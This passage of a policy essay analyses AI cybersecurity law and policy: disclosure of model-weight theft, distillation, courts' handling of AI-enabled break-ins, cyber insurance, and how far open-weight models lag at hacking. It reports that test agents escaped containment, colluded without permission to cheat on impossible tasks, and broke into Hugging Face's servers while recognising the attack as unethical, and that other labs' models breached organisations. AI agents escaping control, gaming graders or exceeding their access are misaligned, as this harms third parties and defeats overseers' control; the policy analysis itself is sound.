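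Sanctions could reach them there. The government could use the 2023 act it used against Ding's company, without first winning a trial. But officials would have to decide that a model's answers contain trade secrets, and the act was not written with distillation in mind. China has also promised to retaliate.

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because a company needs advanced chips to train on millions of answers. That is true, but distillation also lets a company reach a given level of ability with fewer chips. Anthropic itself says competitors can copy abilities this way in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost.

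### What companies have reason to hide

The public learned of Ding's theft from prosecutors, of Cathedral's break-in from a company that sells security, and of the distillation campaigns from a developer that wants stricter export controls. Each had a reason to publicize what it knew, but a developer that discovers a theft of its own weights has much less reason to do so, because customers and investors would ask why its security had failed.

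According to a July 2024 New York Times report, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details about its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer information and was probably a private person without ties to a foreign government. Its response to the recorder in 2026 was much more open, which is some evidence that practice has improved. Keeping a theft secret for a time can also be justified if investigators want to watch the thief without alerting them.

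The lack of a confirmed weight theft is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose thieves had copied the weights of three frontier models, companies noticed half of such thefts, and they announced one in five of those they noticed. Each theft would have a 10% chance of becoming public, and there would be a 73% chance (0.9³) that outsiders had heard of none of the three. If a law made companies disclose nine in ten of the thefts they noticed, that chance would fall to 17%. If companies also noticed nine in ten thefts, it would fall below 1%.

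Existing disclosure rules do not require companies to report every theft of model weights. California and New York require a report only if the theft leads to someone being hurt. A rule the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 requires listed companies to disclose cyber incidents that matter to investors, regardless of whether a thief could use a stolen model to attack other people.

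A better rule would make every frontier developer report to the government:

- any confirmed or suspected copying of its weights, including by a supplier or a customer who held them lawfully
- any theft of important research, and whether it happened through an employee, a supplier or a direct break-in
- how long the company took to notice
- how far back its records of outgoing data go, and which copies of the weights they cover

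The government could keep the reports confidential and publish yearly totals for each route. A company that had found no theft would sign a statement saying so, and an outside auditor would check the statement against the records. Without those records, a company might report no known theft only because nobody had looked for it.

For distillation, developers would need to show an independent evaluator the account records and a sample of the requests. The evaluator could then check which company was responsible and how many of the exchanges were for training, without publishing anything that would help resellers avoid detection.

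## Can courts hold anyone responsible for an AI-enabled break-in?

Liability makes AI companies careful only if victims or prosecutors have a realistic chance of winning in court. They have a fair chance when a company's own agent breaks into a system without being told to, but a much worse one when a criminal or a foreign state uses the company's model to break in.

### The Hugging Face break-in

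On 16 July Hugging Face announced an intrusion into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that AI agents carried out from start to finish. The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. Its staff used an open-weight model to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, because the safeguards on commercial models blocked the work. The company reported the attack to law enforcement but could not tell whose model the agents ran on.

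The agents belonged to OpenAI. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could hack, with reduced safeguards, when the agents left the test environment. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the break-in. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the data they reached included five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

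OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spend six days at its offices examining the episode. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents took part. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. The agents began working together, without permission, on ways to cheat, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how an automated program would score them. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI could redact their report, and they did not examine the company's response.

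OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests on 20 July, a week after the main break-in ended and four days after Hugging Face's announcement. It says that an internal alert on 19 July led it to the connection, and that it then told Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) instead reports that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI publicly disclosed the connection on 21 July. It later quarantined the research model's weights, delayed some training and began building more isolated test environments.

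The earlier warnings may matter most in court. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to a hacking test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents got out again the next day. The technical report concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

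Other AI companies had similar incidents. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests, that a Meta model hacked another company after a "misconfiguration", and that Google made a similar disclosure. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) that the models reasonably took the real systems to be part of the simulation. However, Anthropic, which had found a fourth case by September, judged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real.

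### Why the CFAA does not fit

The CFAA makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Some of its offences cover damage that the intruder caused recklessly or even by accident, but the intruder must still have meant to get in. The same requirement applies when a victim sues under the act.

In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 even though he had not meant to disable them, because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use, and the law did not require him to intend the damage. By contrast, nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant the agents to enter Hugging Face.

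Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised when it happened. OpenAI's staff apparently did not know about the access until it was over. Leonard Bailey, who used to work at the department, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today".

Paul Ohm's exercise of replacing "AI agent" with "employee" works because a company can be guilty of a crime through its employees' actions. Prosecutors can generally attribute an employee's intent to the company if the employee was doing their job and meant, at least partly, to benefit the company. One OpenAI agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and a jury could easily convict an employee who had written that. To convict OpenAI on the same evidence, a court would have to treat the agent's reasoning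 as the company's intent. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that this would be "pretty hard".

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling on agents

Holding someone responsible became harder on 4 August, when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, decided *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon through a user's own account. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and California's computer-access law because the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent. In March a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out while the case continued, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

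The appeals court lifted that order for two reasons, according to the law firm ZwillGen. An AI agent cannot break the CFAA itself, because it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". And when the assistant visits Amazon, the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site.

The first reason helps OpenAI, because an agent is not a person and so cannot supply the intent that its makers lacked. The second could hurt OpenAI. Perplexity could say that its customers were the ones using its agent, but OpenAI used the agents it built, and its own staff set their tasks. However, nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to go to Hugging Face, whereas Perplexity's customers had asked for access to Amazon.

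Courts could still reach a different result. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the question was new and that the court decided it on the facts presented. One of those facts was that Perplexity's assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" (opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). OpenAI's agents, by contrast, worked for days with no person directing them. The court was also reviewing a temporary order, not a final judgment.

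### Does repetition turn an accident into a crime?

Elimu Kajunju argues that only the first such incident could surprise a developer. This argument applies strongly to OpenAI, which has told California's attorney general about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing, according to Xinhua.

If a company runs 1,000 tests a year and one in 500 ends in a break-in, it has an 86% chance of at least one break-in that year (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰). A company that knows this and carries on could well be reckless. But it would be hard to argue that it intends the break-ins, since it would prefer every test to stay contained. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in parts of the CFAA to avoid punishing people who enter a computer by mistake. Kajunju's argument therefore seems weak under the present CFAA. It would be much stronger in a negligence case, or under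 a law like the one Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy propose, which would cover what a developer should have known.

Prosecutors have shown little interest. The FBI had announced no investigation by 24 September, according to Tucker, and no charges have become public since. Kash Patel, the bureau's director, told a Senate hearing that the FBI should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, thinks the Justice Department could use existing laws against a company that tested its agents recklessly, if it wanted to make an example of one. Techdirt quotes a suggestion that the department would be keener to act against a Chinese developer.

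### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Two plaintiffs have sued OpenAI over the break-in, both in state court in San Francisco. Hugging Face is not one of them. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued first, in September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that California's computer-access law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes somebody else to access it. The wording about causing access fits a developer's role better than anything in the CFAA does. The nonprofit also claims that OpenAI cannot blame the agents' autonomy, based on another state law that has been in force since January.

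That second law removes an excuse, but OpenAI can still dispute whether it caused the harm and whether it could have foreseen it. The group also has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. The group alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The warnings in May and June are useful evidence that OpenAI knew. The group may have more trouble showing that it can sue at all, because the computer-access law gives that right to the computer's owner or lessee, which was Hugging Face.

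On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and for breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim requires proof that anyone intended a break-in. In the complaint, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The complaint also covers other incidents. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems, and that some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

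OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out" one company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also said that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI would not be excused if other companies were equally careless, but a judge may well consider what they did when deciding what was unfair.

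The claim that OpenAI misled the public looks stronger to me than the nuisance claim. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents. The state would still have to link that silence to a statement OpenAI made about safety that would mislead a reasonable person. A public nuisance has to affect a whole community or many people, and most of the harm Bonta fears has not happened. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for a nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers, but by then the paint was in a great many houses.

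The state wants a court order, any profits from the alleged violations and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it sued. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total at most $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2). If a judge instead counted one violation for each of a million users who received a misleading statement, they could reach $5 billion. Courts have some freedom in how they count violations. In 2022 a California appeals court approved a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson that counted each of its deceptive communications about a medical device as a violation.

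### When a criminal uses the model

The man who sent an AI agent into Harrow Billing's network may be abroad, out of the courts' reach. If he works for his government, Harrow probably can't sue the government either. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a Maryland man's claim that Ethiopia had spied on his computer. American law lets people sue foreign states for such wrongs only if they took place entirely in the United States, and Ethiopia had acted from abroad.

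Harrow would therefore seek compensation from the model's developer. Courts are reluctant to make one party pay for another's crime, and a company usually has no duty to protect strangers from criminals. The main exception is a crime that the defendant should have guarded against. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock may have to compensate a tenant attacked by a burglar. AI developers test their models for hacking ability and publish reports on criminals who use them, so they could hardly claim that such a crime was unexpected. But a landlord has a contract with the tenant, whereas Harrow may never have dealt with the developer.

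The developer would probably cite *Twitter v. Taamneh*. In 2023, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that Twitter had aided an Islamic State attack by letting the group use its service like everybody else. But that claim required proof that Twitter knowingly helped terrorists, while Harrow would only have to show that the developer was careless. A model that plans and carries out a break-in also contributes more to the crime than a website that displays messages.

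Harrow would also have to prove that better safeguards would probably have prevented the break-in. Suppose stricter safeguards would have blocked 100 criminals from using one model, but 70 of them would have succeeded with another. The safeguards would have prevented 30 break-ins, yet all 100 victims could lose in court, because each break-in would more likely than not have happened anyway.

Harrow first has to find out which model the man used. Hugging Face had expert staff and thousands of recorded events, and still could not work that out from its evidence. OpenAI came forward, but a criminal has no reason to. The developer of a hosted model may have account records that match the attack, but Harrow would not know which developer to ask. If the man ran an open-weight model on his own machine, no developer has such records. He could also have used several models, as the hacker who attacked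 more than 100 companies this autumn apparently did.

Courts have occasionally allowed claims despite this kind of uncertainty. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug sue its makers, with each company liable in proportion to its market share, because nobody could tell whose pills each mother had taken. But those pills were essentially identical, while AI models have very different safeguards, so a court would probably not make a careful developer pay a share of the damage that a careless one allowed.

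### Purely financial losses

Harrow's losses are mostly financial. It has to pay investigators, notify patients and replace customers who leave. Many American courts refuse to make a careless stranger pay for purely financial losses, because such harm can spread without any clear limit. If Harrow could sue, perhaps the dentists who had to cancel appointments could too, and then their suppliers.

California's Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019, in a case about a huge gas leak near Los Angeles that had driven thousands of people from their homes. Local businesses sued the gas company for the income they had lost, and the court ruled that they could not recover it. A firm that lost income because an AI agent disabled a supplier's systems would have much the same difficulty.

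Victims can avoid the rule in some cases. A contract with the developer may provide for compensation, and some courts treat deleted or corrupted data as damaged property. Copied data is harder to count as damaged, because Harrow still has its records. The CFAA lets victims recover the cost of responding to a break-in, but only from someone who violated the act.

### How likely is a careless company to pay?

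The chance that a company has to pay for a break-in its carelessness allowed is roughly

q = T × F × C × R

where T is the chance that the victim traces the break-in to the company, F is the chance that a court then finds the company careless, C is the chance that it accepts that the carelessness caused the harm, and R is the chance that the law compensates the loss. The figures below are invented, but they show how quickly the odds fall when several things have to go right.

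| | Agent breaks in uninstructed | Criminal uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Victim traces the break-in (T) | 90% | 30% |
| Court finds carelessness (F) | 70% | 50% |
| Court accepts causation (C) | 95% | 50% |
| Law compensates the loss (R) | 70% | 70% |
| Company pays (q) | 42% | 5% |

In the earlier practice-network example, a $2 million precaution was worth buying only if the company expected to pay for at least 40% of the harms. If it expected to pay for 42%, the precaution would barely be worth buying. At 5%, the company would expect to save only $250,000 in damages.

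Even the 42% depends on companies identifying themselves. If victims could trace only half of the uninstructed break-ins, the company's chance of paying would fall to 23%, and it would skip the precaution. That gives legislators another reason to make companies report such break-ins.

### The record of cyber insurance

Companies buy insurance against lawsuits, so insurers would affect how much more careful new liability made those companies. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials hoped that insurers would charge careful companies less, as they do for buildings with sprinklers. Schwarcz and Wolff argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that insurers ended up helping companies pay for break-ins but did little to prevent them.

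Most insurers set prices by a company's revenue and industry, because inspecting its computers properly costs too much. They send out long questionnaires instead, but a company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor login even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. Past claims also predict future attacks poorly, because attackers change their methods. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers and led to steep price rises.

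Insurance priced this way can make a company less careful. Suppose a $15,000 security measure would cut Harrow's expected losses from $40,000 a year to $20,000. Without insurance, Harrow would gain $5,000 by buying it. If an insurer covers 90% of the losses and bases the premium on revenue, the measure saves Harrow only $2,000, so Harrow doesn't buy it.

Insurers also worry that one flaw in a widely used product could hit thousands of customers at once. Schwarcz and Wolff report that many policies therefore exclude attacks by states or on critical infrastructure. The wording can decide very large claims. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that insurers could not use a war exclusion to avoid paying the drug company Merck for losses from the NotPetya attack. Lloyd's of London had by then told its insurers to exclude major state-backed attacks more explicitly. A victim may therefore need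 to know who attacked it to know whether its insurer will pay.

An attacker's use of AI is becoming less of an obstacle to an insurance claim. Jones (2026) reports in *Insurance sector begins to offer clarity on AI-related cyber claims* that Beazley, a leading cyber insurer, confirmed in September that it would cover losses from attacks that used AI. Most of the industry had been noncommittal. Such coverage helps firms like Harrow, and it could lead to more lawsuits against AI developers. An insurer that pays a claim usually acquires the customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss. With thousands of claims to compare, it might trace many attacks to one model, and it could afford a lawsuit that Harrow could not.

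AI developers have a harder time getting insurance. Some have considered setting aside investors' money because they cannot buy enough cover, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes much of the problem to a lack of information. Insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether those customers have the controls they describe.

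The best evidence against Schwarcz and Wolff is that cyber insurers helped make multi-factor login standard, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* points out. An insurer can do this without pricing every precaution accurately, by refusing to cover companies that lack a basic one. Start-ups are now competing to help insurers price AI risk, and an employee of one of them has replied to Schwarcz and Wolff in a post for the Institute for Law & AI.

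Frontier developers may also be easier to inspect than ordinary companies, because there are so few of them. An insurer that charges Harrow $5,000 cannot spend $50,000 examining its network, but one that charged a developer $50 million could spend $1 million on an inspection. But with so few customers, insurers would have very little data on losses.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that only regulation that applies before harm occurs is likely to change much about how companies test and protect their models. Their evidence supports this for companies that can pass most of their losses to an insurer, but it is less convincing for a developer that cannot buy enough insurance. That developer pays the damages itself, so it has a strong reason to avoid them, at least until they exceed what it owns. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance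 probably will not work without liability, because a company that never has to pay damages has nothing to insure against.

### What would settle the question

A ruling in either San Francisco case could clarify much of the law on uninstructed break-ins. If the judge in the nonprofit's case decided that a company knowingly causes access when it keeps testing agents that have repeatedly escaped, victims could sue California's AI companies without waiting for a new law. The decision would not bind other courts until a higher court in the state agreed, and it would not change the CFAA. Congress could settle the question nationally by amending the act along the lines that Hawley, Murphy and Ohm suggest.

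No single ruling would do as much for the victims of criminals, because several separate rules stand in their way and most of them vary from state to state. A statute would have to:

- require developers to take reasonable care to prevent their customers from attacking other people, and stop them from using the customer's crime as a defence
- let victims recover the cost of investigation, repair and lost business
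- make developers of hosted models keep account records for long enough to compare them with an attack, and search those records when a court orders it
- let a court presume that poor safeguards contributed to the break-in unless the developer shows otherwise

The last provision would be the most controversial, because developers would sometimes pay for break-ins that would have happened anyway. The statute would also achieve little when the attacker had downloaded an open-weight model from a developer in a country where American judgments can't be enforced.

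## Do limits on leading models work when open models follow?

Open-weight models weaken every limit on leading models, including liability. An export control, a release licence or a well-guarded data centre can keep one model away from attackers, but they may be able to download an equally good open model a few months later. The benefit of these measures depends on how long that open model takes to appear and on what defenders do in the meantime.

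### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored as high as a given open-weight model on a combined index of AI tests and the day the open model's weights were published. By this measure Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

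The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so by 3 December Kimi was 93 days behind. Some studies give the lag at release and others give it on the day of writing. The second method can make the same two models look a month or two further apart.

Other measures of general ability give somewhat longer lags. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds about 4.4 months using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests may be the better guide, because developers can train on public questions, even by accident.

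All these figures count from the day a closed model became available, but developers have their models earlier, as Raschka notes. If a company tests a model privately for two months, defenders who get access during the tests have two months more than the published lag suggests.

General ability is also a poor guide to hacking ability. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found in July that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in general ability but only four months behind in hacking. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released the same month, showed the opposite pattern. It was 95 days behind on Raschka's index, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was much worse at hacking than the leading American models. On the 32-step practice network, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached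 28.5. In a test of attacks on browser software, it never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20.

Britain's AISI has measured most carefully how far open models lag behind leading ones at hacking. In July, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 tasks that each test a single skill, and on simulated company networks. It put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, combined several hacking tests into one index. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the lag had "broadly held".

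| Test | Best open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, single skills, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, practice networks, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, combined index, October | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of spring 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, new practice networks, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | Just under 5 months |

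Barry's figure is the lag as of October. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, so the lag at release was nearly two months shorter and close to AISI's December result.

That result rests on few attempts. Alexander Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that on the first network Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so either model could be clearly better than the other. Attackers might also adapt open models to their task, which AISI had not tried to do for its tests. AISI said in July that it had probably underestimated open models slightly as a result.

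Nobody knows whether open models will keep lagging behind closed ones. Mozilla estimates that the length of task a model can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems unlikely, since copying known methods is easier than discovering new ones. A shortage of chips could also slow Chinese developers, as Pukar Hamal of the company SecurityPal AI argues in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

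### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skills

Kimi K3.1 Pro provides rare evidence on whether a developer can publish a strong model without publishing its hacking ability. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in later training. It removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

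Moonshot then compared versions on its own test, in which a model must write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points).

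They did double the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But an attacker can usually try more than one flaw. With three independent flaws to try, the released model would have a 99.3% chance of exploiting at least one (1 − 0.19³), compared with 99.9% for the other version.

The cuts may have mattered more for Kimi's rank among open models. Moonshot scored DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash at 85.7% on the same test. Kimi would have beaten that score without the cuts, but the released version did not reach it. This fits Moonshot's announced principle that its open releases should not extend the frontier of hacking ability. The company said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open access helps people who check old code that rarely gets a security review.

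Maier points out that outsiders cannot check the comparison, because Moonshot ran it on an internal test. AISI's results partly support the company, because Kimi matched a closed model from June and failed on the hardest network. But AISI also found that Kimi was the first open-weight model to reach that level at taking over networks. A model can apparently trail its open rivals at one kind of hacking and lead them at another.

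Kimi did not refuse any of AISI's tasks. Refusals would have given little protection, because anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing and run it where the developer cannot monitor it.

### What a delay is worth

If an open model of equal ability follows after g months, a limit that lasts m months keeps that ability from attackers for at most

D = min(m, g)

months. The June order kept Fable from the public for less than three weeks, so it could not buy more than that. If the government had kept Mythos 5 away from everyone except trusted defenders from its release on 9 June, it would have bought 148 days, until Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. Both figures are upper limits, because attackers can also steal a model or buy access under a false name.

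A delay helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws. If they fixed nothing between June and November, attackers with Kimi would find the same flaws they could have found with Mythos 5.

Published patching times suggest that 148 days is often barely enough to fix a flaw. The PHP developers took 71 days to release a fix after Calif reported its flaws in August. Owners then have to install the fix. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after a fix became available to patch half of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. About 8% were still open after a year. At this pace, if defenders reported a flaw on the first day of the limit, half the affected systems would be patched after 126 days, 22 days before the open model arrived. If they reported it a month later, most systems would still be exposed when the model arrived.

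How much a five-month delay helps depends on how the software is updated. It is more than enough for Firefox, which normally updates itself, but it doesn't help the owner of an old router whose maker has stopped issuing updates.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing tested this reasoning. Its members used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws before similar models reached attackers, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. By Anthropic's account, that head start lasted about five months, until GLM-5.3 appeared. Anthropic had an interest in presenting a competitor's model as dangerous, but CAISI also tested GLM-5.3 and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. How much the delay helped depends largely on how many fixes for those flaws had reached users by late August.

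Published security fixes can help attackers before they reach users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model developed attacks on six recent Firefox releases, using about $1,000 of computing power per attack. Defenders with a better, restricted model may therefore find a flaw first, then reveal it to attackers with a weaker model by publishing the fix. Limits on the leading model do not prevent this, but software makers can reduce the danger by shipping fixes sooner after publishing them.

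Governments could try to make the defenders' advantage permanent by restricting every new model for its first five months. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, attackers who are always five months behind would have models that can handle tasks about half as long as the defenders' models can. But governments would have to keep restricting new models indefinitely, and the drawbacks of the restrictions would continue as well.

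The lag between leading and open models also affects how much protecting model weights can achieve. A criminal who steals a frontier model gains at most a few months over criminals who wait for an open one. But a state that could steal every new model would never fall behind, which is a reason to protect weights even if each stolen model soon loses its advantage over open ones.

### Attackers who need the best model

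Two newer OpenAI models took over Zero Energy, an AISI network, but Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 could not. An attacker targeting a well-protected company may therefore gain a lot from the best model. The criminal who broke into Harrow Billing would have gained much less, because Harrow hadn't fixed a known flaw. Britain's NCSC found that attackers this autumn mostly did well enough with cheap open models or resold access.

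Limits work best against a fairly small group, mainly spies and well-funded criminals with difficult targets. They are also the most able to get around a limit with stolen identities or a bribed employee. Intelligence services have skilled hackers of their own and depend less on any one model. A limit may still raise their costs or slow them down, and a delay of a few months can matter if a power company is replacing vulnerable equipment. Alexander Martin reports that the NCSC expects open-weight models to match today's best closed ones in 2027.

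Limits on leading models could have a larger effect if they also slowed the open models that follow. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Fable's answers to train Kimi K3, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that such distillation may explain K3's weak hacking results. One possible reason is that Fable's safeguards block most hacking requests, so a company that copies its answers would learn little about hacking. If so, safeguards on closed models also delay open ones. But any such delay was short, because K3.1 Pro closed much of the gap three months later. Moonshot attributes that gain to its own training.

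### What the limits cost

After the June order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that "it is never a good idea to have one option". In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, expected Chinese models, especially open ones, to become an attractive backup for some purposes. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that American limits could help Chinese companies win sales abroad.

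These predictions and statements of concern do not show how many customers moved. The European Union had already begun seeking independence from foreign technology before the order. Price could also explain any move. Mozilla reports that the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed one and scored only three points lower on a widely used index. Leicht himself thought that no other country had enough data centres or chips to make the Trump administration reconsider.

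If customers did leave because of the order, the harm to security could outweigh the lost sales. An American developer can close the account of a foreign customer who starts attacking people, but it can't cut off a customer who has switched to running a downloaded Chinese model.

The harm to defenders is easier to see. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate its break-in after American models refused to help. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) identifies that model as the Chinese GLM-5.2. Safeguards caused this problem, not an export control, but any limit that cannot distinguish a victim from an attacker will have the same effect. Limits on particular uses can also harm defenders. Alexander Martin reports that on 8 December Anthropic announced a ban on code-breaking work with Claude. The ban could hinder people who look for weak encryption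 in order to replace it.

Approving defenders in advance would reduce these problems. But a company cannot wait weeks for approval during a break-in, and a firm like Harrow would probably never apply.

### Proposals to restrict open weights

Governments could lengthen the delay by restricting the open models themselves. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, advised against this because it found too little evidence to justify restrictions, but it asked the government to keep watching the risks. Interest in restrictions returned after the release of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning on 17 August about open models with hacking skills close to those of the best models. Axios reported that the Trump administration seemed to be considering regulation.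 By September, according to Mozilla's chief technology officer, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

An American ban on publishing open models would currently do little against hackers. It would stop Amazon from publishing models like Ergo, but attackers could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about three months ahead of Ergo on Raschka's index. American researchers and small companies would then have to choose between closed models and Chinese open ones.

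The European Union already has some authority over open models. Its AI Act exempts smaller ones from some paperwork, but developers of models above the systemic-risk threshold have the same testing and risk-reduction duties whether the weights are open or closed. The Commission could order a company to withdraw a dangerous open model from the European market, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded, so the testing has to come before publication.

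Governments could also require companies that rent out servers to check customers' identities. Most criminals who wanted to run a model as large as Kimi K3 would have to rent servers, because its 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, far more than an ordinary computer has. Identity checks would work less well for GLM-5.3, whose 320 billion parameters would need only about 160 gigabytes at the same precision. As smaller models improve, more attackers will be able to run capable ones at home. According to a column in Lawfare, everyone will eventually have a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and keeping such models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle".

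A waiting period would be less drastic than a ban. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, and it offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. Two weeks is much less than the 126 days it took to fix half the affected systems in the patching example. If open developers waited three months longer than they do now, the gap between Mythos 5 and an open equivalent would grow from 148 days to about 239. Defenders could then report a flaw as late as day 113, instead of day 22, and still see half the affected systems fixed before the open model came out. They would gain this time only if Chinese developers took part.

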